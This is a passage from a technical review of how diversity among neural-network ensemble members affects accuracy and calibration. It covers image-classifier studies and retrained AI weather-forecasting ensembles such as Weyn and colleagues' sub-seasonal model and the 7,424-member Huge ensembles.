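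Networks with similar internal features can still make different errors, and the errors are what matter for an ensemble. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) finds that two bird classifiers with different seeds rely on highly similar visual concepts, and *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) finds nearly duplicate filters in networks with different starting weights. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 64 ImageNet classifiers of different designs, along with sets of models that differ in objective or data, and concludes that no single one of these factors explains which features models share. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a standard measure of feature similarity was not well correlated with overlap in errors, so this conclusion need not conflict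 with the large effect of data on errors.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) provides more recent evidence on errors, from 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The models come from eight families, each a line of related models, often in several sizes. The average error correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By a measure based on all the pairwise correlations, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. Models within a family differ by more than a seed, and models from different families differ in data and training as well as design, so the gap between the two averages reflects more than architecture.

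Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also combined models of unequal accuracy. Adding a version of CLIP-S with only 63% accuracy still raised the ResNet-50's result to about 78%, because its errors were so different. But when the gap is too wide, averaging can give a worse result than the better model alone. Averaging MPL, a model with 90.2% accuracy, with the ResNet-50 gave 89.0%, although exactly one of the two was right on 17% of images. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examines when more diversity stops helping.

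## When extra diversity is worth less than better members

Weighing disagreement against accuracy requires measuring both in the same units. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* uses the Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. It extends the predictive diversity of the squared-error identity to other losses. Under Jensen's inequality, which gives the gap its name, the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses if the loss is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards.

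Suppose two classifiers can answer only "dog" or "cat", and the photograph shows a dog. One gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. With the logarithmic loss used earlier, their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, with a loss of 0.511, so the Jensen gap is 0.144. The pair's loss is still much higher than the first classifier's loss of 0.105.

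If the photograph had shown a cat, the same two predictions would have had a gap of 0.413. The value of a disagreement therefore depends on the right answer under logarithmic loss, but not under the Brier score. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gap in the Brier score equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, which is 0.18 in this example for either animal.

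A change to the members that widens the gap by 0.05 helps only if it raises their average loss by less than 0.05.

### Training networks to disagree

One way to increase diversity is to add a term to the training loss that rewards members for disagreeing. Reversing the term's sign penalises disagreement. *Pathologies* describes 574 ensembles of image classifiers trained to encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging it improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks but worsened 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks. Discouraging it often did the large networks no harm.

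The 61% is a modest majority, and ensembles that share a design and a dataset are not independent trials. But the members' level of confidence is a plausible cause of the contrast with small networks. In each row of the hypothetical figures below, two members start with the same prediction and then move apart.

| Starting prediction | Probability of the right class, before | After | Ensemble loss, before | After | Jensen gap, after |
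|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| Confident and right | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.79 | 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.006 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.21 and 0.01 | 4.605 | 2.207 | 0.876 |

When members give the right class a moderate probability, one can move up and another down without changing their average. Members that already give it 0.99 have almost no room to move up, so they can disagree only if at least one of them gives it a lower probability. In the second row, this raises the ensemble's loss more than tenfold and produces only a tiny gap.

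Pushing members' predictions apart helps when they are confidently wrong. But the extra training term that does this applies equally to every training image, and a large network can fit nearly all of them, so the term acts mostly on predictions that are already right and confident. Small networks are uncertain about more of their training images, and disagreement does less harm on those.

The percentages are the share of ensembles that got worse, not how much worse they got. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) measured the damage for an extreme case on ImageNet in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. They compared independent training with joint training, in which all the members are trained together to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction. That loss equals the average member loss minus the Jensen gap, so joint training encourages diversity at full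 weight.

| Network | Members | Accuracy, independent training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (1×) | 5 | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.3% | 54.7% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (0.5×) | 10 | 61.0% | 53.4% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.3% | 42.7% |

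Joint training directly optimises what the test measures, yet it lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points. The compact SqueezeNet lost the most and ResNet-34 the least, so overconfidence in large networks cannot fully explain the losses at this strength. The table also shows how much the choice of member matters, with three independently trained ResNet-34s beating five ResNet-18s by five points.

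### Mixed architectures against stronger members

Networks with different architectures can disagree without a training penalty that damages them, which makes them a fairer test of whether diversity is worth having. The second experiment in *Pathologies* compares 1,050 mixed-architecture ensembles with 22 single-architecture ensembles on CIFAR-10, and 427 with three on ImageNet. The mixed ensembles vary in training procedure as well as architecture.

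When members were equally good on average, the mixed ensembles generally had the lower loss. This agrees with the results Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues got from pairs matched for accuracy. But differences in member quality had a larger effect than differences in diversity. Ensembles of stronger networks did better even though stronger networks tend to disagree less, so a forecaster who chooses a weaker model for diversity will often end up with a worse ensemble.

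The ImageNet evidence for the first finding includes only three same-architecture ensembles, so it is much weaker than the total number of ensembles suggests. Three are too few to show how seed ensembles perform across the whole range of member quality, no matter how many mixed ensembles they are compared with, and one unusually good or bad design among them would shift the comparison. The 22 ensembles on CIFAR-10 give a better baseline. Such imbalances arise easily because published collections contain many designs but few seeds per design. For example, the 78 ImageNet models that Abe and colleagues reused in 2022 had one seed each.

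The finding about stronger members does not depend on those three ensembles, since the mixed ones alone cover a wide range of quality.

### The exception for regression

Most weather forecasting is regression, the prediction of a quantity, such as temperature, on a continuous scale. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* makes an exception for regression. A probability cannot exceed 1, but a temperature forecast can be too high or too low, so the members' errors can cancel. If two members both correctly forecast 20 degrees and training pushes them to 15 and 25, their mean is still 20, so disagreement need not harm a prediction that is already right.

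To test this, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR images with a squared-error loss, treating the class labels as numbers to match. Encouraging disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles. This supports the explanation, because the networks benefited even though the images still came from a classification dataset. The result is limited evidence about weather, because 16 ensembles are few and the label for each class is either 0 or 1, whereas a temperature can take any value in a range.

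Like probabilities, some weather variables have a hard limit; rainfall, for example, can't be negative. If two members correctly forecast a dry day, they could disagree only if at least one forecast rain instead, and no member can forecast less than zero to cancel that error in the mean.

Cancellation also has a weakness as an argument for diversity. The pair that forecasts 15 and 25 has a diversity of 25 by the squared-error identity, but its mean is no better than before. The members have simply become worse by the same amount. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, and they looked for it in four regression tasks on tabular data. They trained ensembles on

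average member loss − β × diversity

and raised β from 0, which is independent training, to 1, which is joint training. Above 1, the objective can fall without limit, because members can drift apart faster than their own losses grow.

As β approached 1, diversity on the test data rose sharply, often far above the squared error of the ensemble mean. Jeffares and colleagues then subtracted each member's constant offset, which is how much higher or lower its predictions were on average than the others'. This typically removed about half of the diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. Near β = 1, dropping a few members at random raised the error steeply, because the dropped members' errors no longer balanced those of the remaining members. At lower values of β, dropping members did little harm.

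So regression avoids one drawback of disagreement but still allows disagreement that has no value. Constant offsets would also give a weather ensemble the same extra spread every day. In most of these experiments, collusion appeared only close to full joint training, and Jeffares and colleagues think partial joint training may be workable. Independent training does not reward members for offsetting one another in this way, whether they differ in seed or architecture.

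### Whether one larger network can replace the ensemble

If stronger members matter more than diverse ones, a single larger network may be a better use of computation. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, differing only in seed, with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with layers four times as wide. The ensemble and the single network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set that was collected in the same way but is harder for classifiers.

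They also measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles of equal performance. Averaging over seeds and widening the network therefore helped on mostly the same images. The disagreement among the four small networks largely indicated where a larger network would do better.

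Abe and colleagues next asked whether ensembles cope better with unfamiliar, or "shifted", data. Among single networks, accuracy on shifted images tends to rise almost linearly with accuracy on ordinary test images. A model has "effective robustness" if it does better on the shifted images than this relation predicts. Neither seed ensembles nor mixed-architecture ensembles showed effective robustness. Each mixed-architecture ensemble combined four randomly chosen models of similar accuracy.

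In contrast, Zaidi and colleagues found that varying the building blocks cut the error much more on damaged CIFAR-10 images than on ordinary ones. They chose members that worked well together on damaged validation images, whereas Abe and colleagues chose at random from models of similar accuracy. Mixing designs may therefore add robustness only when someone selects members for it.

Abe and colleagues still call ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

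There is also a theoretical case for the equivalence in regression. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models, which resemble networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while only the output layer learns. They proved that when each model has more hidden units than training examples, and so can fit its data exactly, the average of infinitely many such models gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

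The same reasoning holds approximately for finite models. All the models have the same expected prediction, so averaging can reduce only the variance due to their random features. Averaging M models divides that variance by M, and making one model M times as wide reduces it by about the same factor. The equivalence is exact when training puts no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the difference between the two limits grows at most in proportion to the penalty's strength. In small tests on California house prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks also performed about as well as single larger networks with the same total number of weights.

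By the same argument, the variance across seeds measures how much we would expect a prediction to change if the model became infinitely wide. Dern and colleagues show that this variance matches a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features. So a seed ensemble's spread may be a poor guide to forecast uncertainty even when its mean is accurate.

The proof assumes that all members' features are drawn from the same distribution, as they are when members share a design and differ only in their random seed. Members with different designs would generally converge to different infinite-width models, and the theorem does not imply that widening any one of them would reproduce their average.

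In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Kirsch reports that disagreement among ensemble members collapses as networks become more complex. Kirsch suggests that a large network may already act as an ensemble of smaller parts (implicit ensembling), so separate copies disagree less.

In language models, the equivalence can fail when data are scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited training to 200 million tokens, or word pieces, and estimated the lowest loss achievable with unlimited computation. They carefully tuned single models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and extrapolated to infinite size, where the estimated loss was 3.43. When they instead averaged 300-million-parameter models that differed only in seed, the estimated loss with infinitely many members was 3.34, and three members were enough to beat 3.43. Infinite-size estimates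 changed by at most 0.02 when repeated with other seeds, so the difference is probably real.

The two results are compatible. To stop their models from overfitting, Kim and colleagues had to penalize large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual, while the theory covers models with little or no penalty. Kim and colleagues also averaged the models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, whereas Abe and colleagues averaged the probabilities.

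Kim and colleagues then tuned the training settings for the performance of the whole ensemble instead of a single model. The best settings used more passes through the data and a weaker penalty, which made each member overfit more but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Here somewhat worse members made a better ensemble, the opposite of the usual result in *Pathologies*. However, the training loss did not reward disagreement between members.

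A single network could still hold most of what the ensemble had learned. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size and also beat the 3.43 limit. A network of this size could therefore represent the better solution, although ordinary training on the original data did not find it.

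### Comparing the ensemble with its best member

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, object to using the Jensen gap to explain why ensembles work. The gap compares an ensemble with its average member, but anyone choosing a single network would want a better one than that. It also cannot explain why seed ensembles often beat all their members, or why the loss keeps falling as members are added. Their own explanation starts from the fact that networks of the same design give different answers on individual images but have the same overall distribution of answers. They also maintain that ensembling works by a different mechanism from enlarging a network, even though Abe and colleagues found that the improvements from the two are correlated.

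The objection correctly limits what we can conclude from the gap. But the gap still measures exactly how much the ensemble gains or loses when one set of members is swapped for another, which is how *Pathologies* uses it.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 ResNet-18s with different seeds on simulated climate data to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. From three months of ocean temperatures, heat content and winds, each network predicted which of four categories the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months. Averaged over all lead times, the ensemble beat every member. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 to 20 members.

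The ensemble's advantage was only partial in the first three months, when it picked the right category more often than its best member but had a worse Brier score and logarithmic loss. The members' probabilities were already well calibrated, and averaging made them less sharp, so the ensemble was underconfident for its accuracy. A simple adjustment that sharpened its probabilities largely corrected this. Training separate networks for each lead time also removed the disadvantage, which suggests that learning to forecast all 24 months at once had contributed to it.

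McAfee and Barnes trained two more ensembles on longer periods of the simulations, and the members disagreed less as the training data grew. They then tested all three ensembles on simulated conditions up to 2098. From about 2040, the members' forecasts got worse and disagreed more, especially in the ensembles whose training data left out the warmer decades. Averaging helped more as disagreement grew, so the ensembles' forecasts worsened more slowly than those of their average member.

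This differs from what Abe and colleagues found for photographs. Their networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but hardly more than on familiar images about which the individual networks were equally unsure. In the El Niño forecasts, at lead times beyond about ten months, individual networks became slightly more confident in the warmer climate, but networks trained from different seeds disagreed more, so their disagreement gave a warning that their individual confidence did not.

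## The first retrained weather ensembles

Researchers began building weather ensembles from retrained networks around 2020, when AI forecasts were still much less accurate than physics-based ones. Two studies from that period each used a single architecture, so their results show the effect of retraining but not whether mixed architectures would have done better. Later ensembles contain dozens of retrained networks with stronger designs.

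### One network trained 50 times

Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble neural network forecasts with singular value decomposition*, used a small convolutional network that forecasts only the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about five and a half kilometres up. Maps of this height show the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. They trained the network on Northern Hemisphere data from 1976 to 2016, taken from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. They trained it to minimise the squared error six hours ahead and made longer forecasts by repeatedly feeding its output back in as input.

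Scher and Messori trained this network 50 times with different seeds. Some runs gave very poor forecasts at longer lead times even though their errors at six hours were small. They therefore kept only the 20 runs with the most skill at 60 hours, measured on the last year of the training data.

The version that Scher and Messori published in a journal in 2021 compares these 20 networks with three kinds of ensemble that need no retraining:

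- For random perturbations, they added independent noise to every grid point of the starting state.
- For singular vectors, they calculated how strongly each value in the forecast responds to a small change in each value of the starting state. A standard matrix decomposition of these responses gives the patterns that grow fastest. They added a random mixture of the leading patterns to one member's starting state and subtracted the same mixture from another's.
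- For dropout, they switched off a random share of the network's units during the forecast, although the network had trained with all of them on. Some later models train with dropout on the CRPS instead.

| Ensemble | Members | Setting with the lowest RMSE at 60 hours | RMSE and CRPS | Correlation between spread and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks | 20 | Nothing to tune | Lowest | Slightly better up to three days, then falls |
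| Random perturbations | 100 | Noise of 3% of the data's standard deviation | Higher | Slightly worse up to three days |
| Singular vectors | 100 | 40 patterns, chosen for growth over 24 hours | Higher | Slightly better up to three days |
| Dropout | 100 | 0.1% of units switched off | Higher | Slightly worse up to three days |

All four ensembles had a lower RMSE than a single network. The retrained ensemble did best, even though it had only a fifth as many members as the others. Selection does not explain its advantage over a single network, because the single-network score is the average over the same 20 selected runs.

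The four ensembles had very similar spread, and with all 20 members, the retrained ensemble's spread roughly matched its RMSE. The last column gives the correlation between each day's spread and its error, which was between about 0.45 and 0.65 for every method and lead time.

Spread alone was easy to increase. When Scher and Messori tuned the methods for the highest correlation between spread and error instead of the lowest RMSE, the best settings for noise, singular vectors and dropout were all ten times as large. For the two methods that perturb the starting state, these settings improved the correlation at most lead times but made RMSE and CRPS markedly worse. GEFS, an American physics-based ensemble, had much lower RMSE and CRPS than any of the network ensembles but about the same correlation.

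### What selecting the best runs does to diversity

Keeping the best 20 of 50 runs usually reduces diversity, because failed runs produce forecasts far from the others. Suppose four networks have errors of 1, −1, 2 and 10 degrees. Their mean is 3 degrees too high, for a squared error of 9, and their diversity is 17.5. Removing the fourth network lowers diversity to 1.56, but it also lowers the squared error of the mean to 0.44.

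Selecting networks by individual skill can also remove a useful member. If the errors are 1, 2, 3 and −4 degrees, the fourth network is again the worst, but its error offsets those of the other three. Dropping it raises the squared error of the mean from 0.25 to 4. Unlike ranking the networks one by one, the greedy selection that Wenzel and colleagues used for image classifiers can detect such cases.

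The runs that Scher and Messori discarded probably resembled the first example more than the second, since the worst of them failed badly within a few days. Comparing their ensemble with 20 runs drawn at random from the 50 would show how much diversity the selection removed. Their ensemble also took more computation to train than its size suggests, because 50 training runs produced only 20 members.

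### Thirty-two models from eight training runs

Weyn, Durran and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, got more members from each training run by using saved checkpoints as members. Their convolutional network predicted six variables for the whole globe on a grid of about 150 km and took six to eight days to train on one graphics processor. They trained it from eight seeds and, after at least the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), saved a checkpoint every ten epochs.

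They then tested every checkpoint on four-week forecasts of temperature at the 850-hectopascal level, about 1.5 km up. The four best from each run became ensemble members, so eight training runs produced 32 models. Many checkpoints did as well at four weeks as the finished network, and a few did better, because the training loss covered only the first 24 hours of a forecast. Three of the 32 occasionally produced unrealistic weather patterns and needed two more epochs of training with a different optimiser.

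Weyn and colleagues report, without giving figures, that checkpoints from one run had nearly as much spread between them as models from separate runs. Fort and colleagues found instead that checkpoints from one run of an image classifier made similar predictions, while models trained from new seeds made different ones. The training method may explain part of the difference. The weather models' validation error kept oscillating from epoch to epoch, which Weyn and colleagues took as a sign that the weights were still changing substantially.

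A rollout also amplifies small differences over many steps, whereas a classifier predicts in one step. After several weeks, two forecasts of a chaotic atmosphere can differ about as much as the weather on two unrelated days, whether they come from different seeds or neighbouring checkpoints, so equal spread at that range would not show that errors from checkpoints of one run are as independent as errors from separate runs. Measuring the error correlation within and between runs at short lead times would be a better test.

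Weyn and colleagues also varied the starting state, using the ten perturbed versions that come with ERA5. With one network and ten starting states, the spread shrank over the first 36 hours and stayed far below the RMSE. Doubling the perturbations helped only a little. With or without the doubling, the ensemble mean became worse than climatology, a forecast of the normal weather for the date, between days 7 and 8.

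The 32 models, all started from the same state, did much better. Their spread was about 80% of the RMSE at day 8 and almost 95% at day 14. Their mean was still slightly better than climatology at day 14. Combining the 32 models with the ten starting states gave 320 members, but over the first two weeks the RMSE and spread were almost the same as with the models alone. The larger ensemble was clearly better only at longer lead times, after the researchers corrected each model's average bias.

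These results probably understate how much varied starting states can contribute. Singular vectors, which are chosen for rapid growth, gave Scher and Messori only slightly less spread than retraining did, but the ERA5 perturbations were not chosen this way. Weyn and colleagues suggest that combining singular vectors with retrained networks might have worked better than either alone, but Scher and Messori did not test the combination.

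### Scores at two to six weeks

Weyn and colleagues built their ensemble for sub-seasonal forecasts, which predict average weather over one or two weeks at lead times of two to six weeks. They compared its 320 members with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on 208 start dates in 2017 and 2018. The table gives a skill score for forecasts of whether near-ground temperature will be below, near or above normal. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always gives each category a probability of one third scores 0.

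| Forecast days | Retrained ensemble | ECMWF | ECMWF's 2011 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 | 0.121 | 0.247 | 0.135 |
| 19–25 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| 26–32 | 0.076 | 0.145 | 0.030 |

ECMWF scored about twice as high throughout. The retrained ensemble did better than ECMWF's 2011 system from day 19, but that system's figures come from forecasts for 1995–2001, so the comparison is rough.

The two ensembles scored closer together on CRPS for temperature at 850 hectopascals. ECMWF was clearly better in week 2 and slightly better in week 3, and the two were essentially tied in week 4 and in weeks 5–6. The CRPS formula slightly favours larger ensembles, but for well-calibrated forecasts, going from 50 to 320 members changes the score by less than 2%. Both ensembles had only modest skill at this range, and climatology was the next best forecast.

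ECMWF had an advantage partly because its model includes an ocean. The network received no ocean data and missed the start of a weak El Niño in 2018. All 32 retrained models lacked this data, so adding more seeds could not have supplied it. The network was faster, producing all 320 six-week forecasts in about three minutes on one graphics processor.

### Why networks with similar errors drift apart

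Both groups trained their networks on forecasts of a day or less and then ran them for much longer. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (Zhou, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the inputs in a rollout gradually move away from the training data, so errors compound.

A simple calculation shows why a small error at six hours does not guarantee a good forecast at 60. Suppose that every step adds a new error of 1 unit and multiplies the existing error by a growth factor a. After n steps the total error is

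1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹

| Growth factor per six-hour step | Error after 6 hours | After 60 hours | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 15.9 | 57.3 |

All three networks look identical after one step, and a one-step loss does little to control the growth factor. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore have the same training error but very different rollouts, as Scher and Messori found. The same sum describes the gap between two networks if each step adds 1 unit of new disagreement. In practice, new errors partly cancel old ones and growth varies with the weather, so real gaps widen less regularly.

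The effect is easiest to see in very long simulations. In *ACE*, Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023) trained a network from five seeds to imitate a physics-based atmosphere model. The five had very similar errors at six hours and all ran stably for ten years, but the biases in their average climate differed by up to a factor of four, depending on the variable. The researchers reported their remaining results for the seed with the best climate.

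Seeds do not always matter this much. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes two versions of a newer model, each trained from four seeds, and all eight networks ran for 1,000 years without drifting. Differences appeared with longer training. The error in five-year simulations levelled off by epoch 20 for every seed, but the worst error in 81-year simulations kept growing, passing 1.5 degrees by epoch 120 for two seeds. Checkpoints with similar short-range errors can therefore behave differently in a long run, which supports Weyn and colleagues' decision to choose theirs by performance at four weeks.

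Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, found a milder version of the effect in simulated fluids and chemical reactions. Retraining with a second seed hardly changed the errors after one step, but some models' errors differed visibly between seeds late in 100-step rollouts.

### Why the spread can have the wrong size

When networks drift apart, their ensemble has spread, but that spread also has to match the error of the ensemble mean. If the members' errors have correlation ρ, the correlation formula gives a variance of (1 − ρ)σ² around the members' mean and, for a large ensemble, an MSE of ρσ² for that mean. The two are equal only when ρ is 0.5. If the members are unbiased and equally accurate, the ratios that Weyn and colleagues report correspond to a ρ of about 0.6 at day 8 and just over 0.5 at day 14. Training each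 network separately on squared error does not push ρ towards 0.5.

In the first version of Scher and Messori's study, the spread of the retrained networks matched their error much better in one system than in another. In a simple chaotic model with 40 variables, spread and error were almost identical. In Plasim, a simplified model of the global atmosphere, ten retrained networks again had the most accurate mean, but their spread was far too small. The Plasim forecasts started from exact states, so errors in the starting data cannot explain the shortfall. The networks must have shared most of their errors, because of limits in their common design or information missing from their inputs.

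Spread also depends on how fast a network amplifies differences, and AI models often do this at the wrong rate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, made tiny changes to starting states. In physics-based models, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps, they grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. The version with one-hour steps amplified them almost as fast as a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3.

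Hassanzadeh and colleagues changed the starting state rather than the weights, but once two forecasts differ, later steps amplify or damp the difference regardless of its cause. The AI and physics-based models behaved similarly for larger perturbations, so the problem matters most when ensemble members start very close together.

Whether a difference grows also depends on its pattern. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random noise in its first step, while singular vector perturbations grow from the start. The damping resembles the early loss of spread that Weyn and colleagues saw with the ERA5 perturbations.

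Training on longer rollouts would penalise networks whose errors grow too fast, but it can make the spread worse. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) tests ensembles of forecasts that start at different times and predict the same moment, and finds that training over several steps damages their calibration. This is probably because squared error pulls forecasts towards the average outcome, more strongly at long lead times. GraphCast, which is trained on such rollouts, gives better single forecasts than Pangu-Weather, but ensembles built this way from each model perform about equally well.

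## Large retrained ensembles with perturbed starting conditions

Weyn and colleagues gained little in the first two weeks of the forecast by adding perturbed starting states to their 32 retrained models, but the perturbations grew too slowly to be a good test. Two later ensembles combine many versions of one network with perturbations designed to grow. Both come close to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which raises the question of how much of their spread comes from the networks and how much from the starting states.

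### Twenty-nine networks from separate training runs

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Huge ensembles*, built their ensemble from a type of neural network called a spherical Fourier neural operator. The network first turns the weather variables at each grid point into a longer list of numbers. Eight blocks then process the resulting maps. Each block breaks the maps into waves that fit on a sphere, multiplies the waves by learned factors, turns them back into maps, and adjusts the values at each point with a small fully connected network. A last stage converts the result into a forecast six hours ahead. Because the method accounts for the shape of the globe, errors build up more slowly when forecasts are fed back into the network to predict further ahead.

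The network predicts 74 variables on a 0.25° grid. Mahesh and colleagues trained it on ERA5 to minimise squared error one step ahead, and avoided training over several steps, which can blur forecasts. They compared versions with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion weights, using ensembles of forecasts that start at nine neighbouring times and predict the same moment. They chose the largest version because its spread–skill ratio was closest to 1 and it kept the most fine detail. Network size therefore affected the spread even before they varied the seed.

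Mahesh and colleagues trained 34 networks, each from different random starting weights, and used 29 of them. They call each finished network a checkpoint, but each comes from its own training run, whereas many of the checkpoints in Weyn and colleagues' ensemble share a run. The 29 networks have the same design, data and training recipe, so they form a seed ensemble. They report that each network took 16 hours to train on 256 graphics processors, which comes to about 139,000 processor-hours for all 34.

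To decide how many networks to use, the researchers drew random samples of 4, 9, 14 and so on up to 34 networks, with 100 samples of each size. They measured the spread of five-day forecasts started on 52 dates in 2018. For near-ground temperature, wind speed and water vapour, the spread levelled off at about 29 networks. They concluded that 29 networks adequately represent all those that this training method could produce.

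A spread that levels off as networks are added does not show that the networks differ enough. The variance calculation corrects for the number of networks, so independent draws from one population have the same expected variance at any sample size. Larger samples mainly make the estimate steadier. Twenty-nine nearly identical networks would also reach a plateau, but at a lower level. Measuring what each extra training run adds to the forecast would require plotting the RMSE or CRPS against the number of networks.

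### Breeding perturbations that grow

Bred vectors are perturbations that a forecaster obtains by letting a model amplify small differences and repeatedly scaling them back down. The American ensemble GEFS formerly used them. Singular vectors also pick out growing patterns, but breeding needs only ordinary forecasts and no matrix calculation. Mahesh and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Take the ERA5 weather state from shortly before the forecast's start, and add smooth random noise, with features about 500 km across, to the height of the 500-hectopascal surface.
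2. Run the network forward one six-hour step from the perturbed state and from the original state.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other. The difference covers all 74 variables and is strongest in the patterns that the network amplifies.
4. Scale the difference to a chosen size, separately in each hemisphere so that neither one dominates.
5. Add the scaled difference to the next ERA5 state and repeat steps 2 to 4, ending with the state from which the forecast starts.
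6. Add the final perturbation to the starting state for one member and subtract it for another.

Mahesh and colleagues set the size of each variable's perturbation to 0.35 times the network's RMSE at 48 hours, a factor they tuned on forecasts for 2018. The resulting patterns look more physical than random noise. In one example, the temperature perturbation near the ground averaged 0.56 degrees over land and 0.27 over the ocean. The team later found that their code had used the wrong sun angle in the early breeding steps, but correcting it hardly changed the scores.

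They bred the perturbations separately for each of the 29 networks, because two networks may amplify different patterns. The smaller version of the ensemble adds and subtracts one bred vector per network, giving 58 members. The huge version does the same with 128 bred vectors per network, giving 256 starting states for each network and 7,424 members in total.

### Networks alone, perturbations alone and both together

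One experiment in the study compares the two sources of spread. It covers 52 forecasts from 2018.

| Ensemble | Networks | Starting states per network | Members | Spread–skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks only | 29 | 1, unperturbed | 29 | Too low at short lead times, approaches 1 later |
| Perturbations only | 1 | 58 | 58 | Too low at about 3–5 days |
| Both | 29 | 2 | 58 | Best balance across lead times |

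The different ensemble sizes hardly affect the comparison. The study's formula for the ratio doesn't correct for size, but a perfect ensemble would score 0.97 with 29 members and 0.98 with 58.

The best evidence about seeds comes from the two ensembles with 58 members. Replacing one network with 29 reduced the shortage of spread at three to five days, when weather systems a thousand kilometres across have had time to develop differently. Part of the improvement may come from the perturbations, because the 29 networks also used 29 separately bred ones. The result for perturbations alone also depends on a single network, and a network trained from another seed might amplify the same perturbations faster or more slowly.

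Mahesh and colleagues argue that the networks-only ensemble has too little spread early in the forecast because it omits uncertainty about the starting state. Training on squared error may also contribute, because it leaves the networks with shared errors. Perturbing the starting states would raise the spread in either case, so the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment measures only the ratio of spread to error. Mahesh and colleagues give the CRPS for the combined ensemble but not for networks alone or perturbations alone, so it is unclear how much either improved the forecasts. They also used 2018 to tune the perturbations and choose the number of networks, which could favour the combined ensemble.

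They evaluated the combined ensemble on 732 forecasts from 2020, a year they had not used for training or tuning. Its CRPS was 12 to 18 hours behind that of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for temperature, humidity and the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, so its five-day forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's forecasts for five and a half days or slightly longer. The two ensembles scored equally well on east–west wind near the ground. At short lead times, the spread was too small for every variable except the 500-hectopascal height. Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge that GenCast and NeuralGCM, which have built-in randomness, do better on both CRPS and spread.

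### Adding members without adding networks

For the second part of the study, Mahesh and colleagues ran the 7,424-member ensemble from every day of summer 2023. This took about 18,000 processor-hours, far less than training the networks. Running a 15-day forecast from another perturbed starting state takes one processor about a minute, whereas adding a new seed first requires more than 4,000 processor-hours of training.

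Going from 58 to 7,424 members improved the CRPS by less than about 5%. Size alone should improve it by 1.7% if the forecasts are well calibrated, because the uncorrected CRPS penalises small ensembles. Both ensembles use the same 29 networks, so the extra members cannot reduce errors that all 29 share.

The extra members were more useful for rare events. On 23 August 2023, Kansas City was extremely hot and humid. Ten days earlier, none of ECMWF's members had forecast both the temperature and the humidity that occurred, but some members of the huge ensemble had. Over the whole summer, the temperature exceeded every ECMWF member's forecast in about 3.5% of cases, and the huge ensemble covered most of these. Mahesh and colleagues point out that a forecaster cannot know in advance which of the thousands of members will be right.

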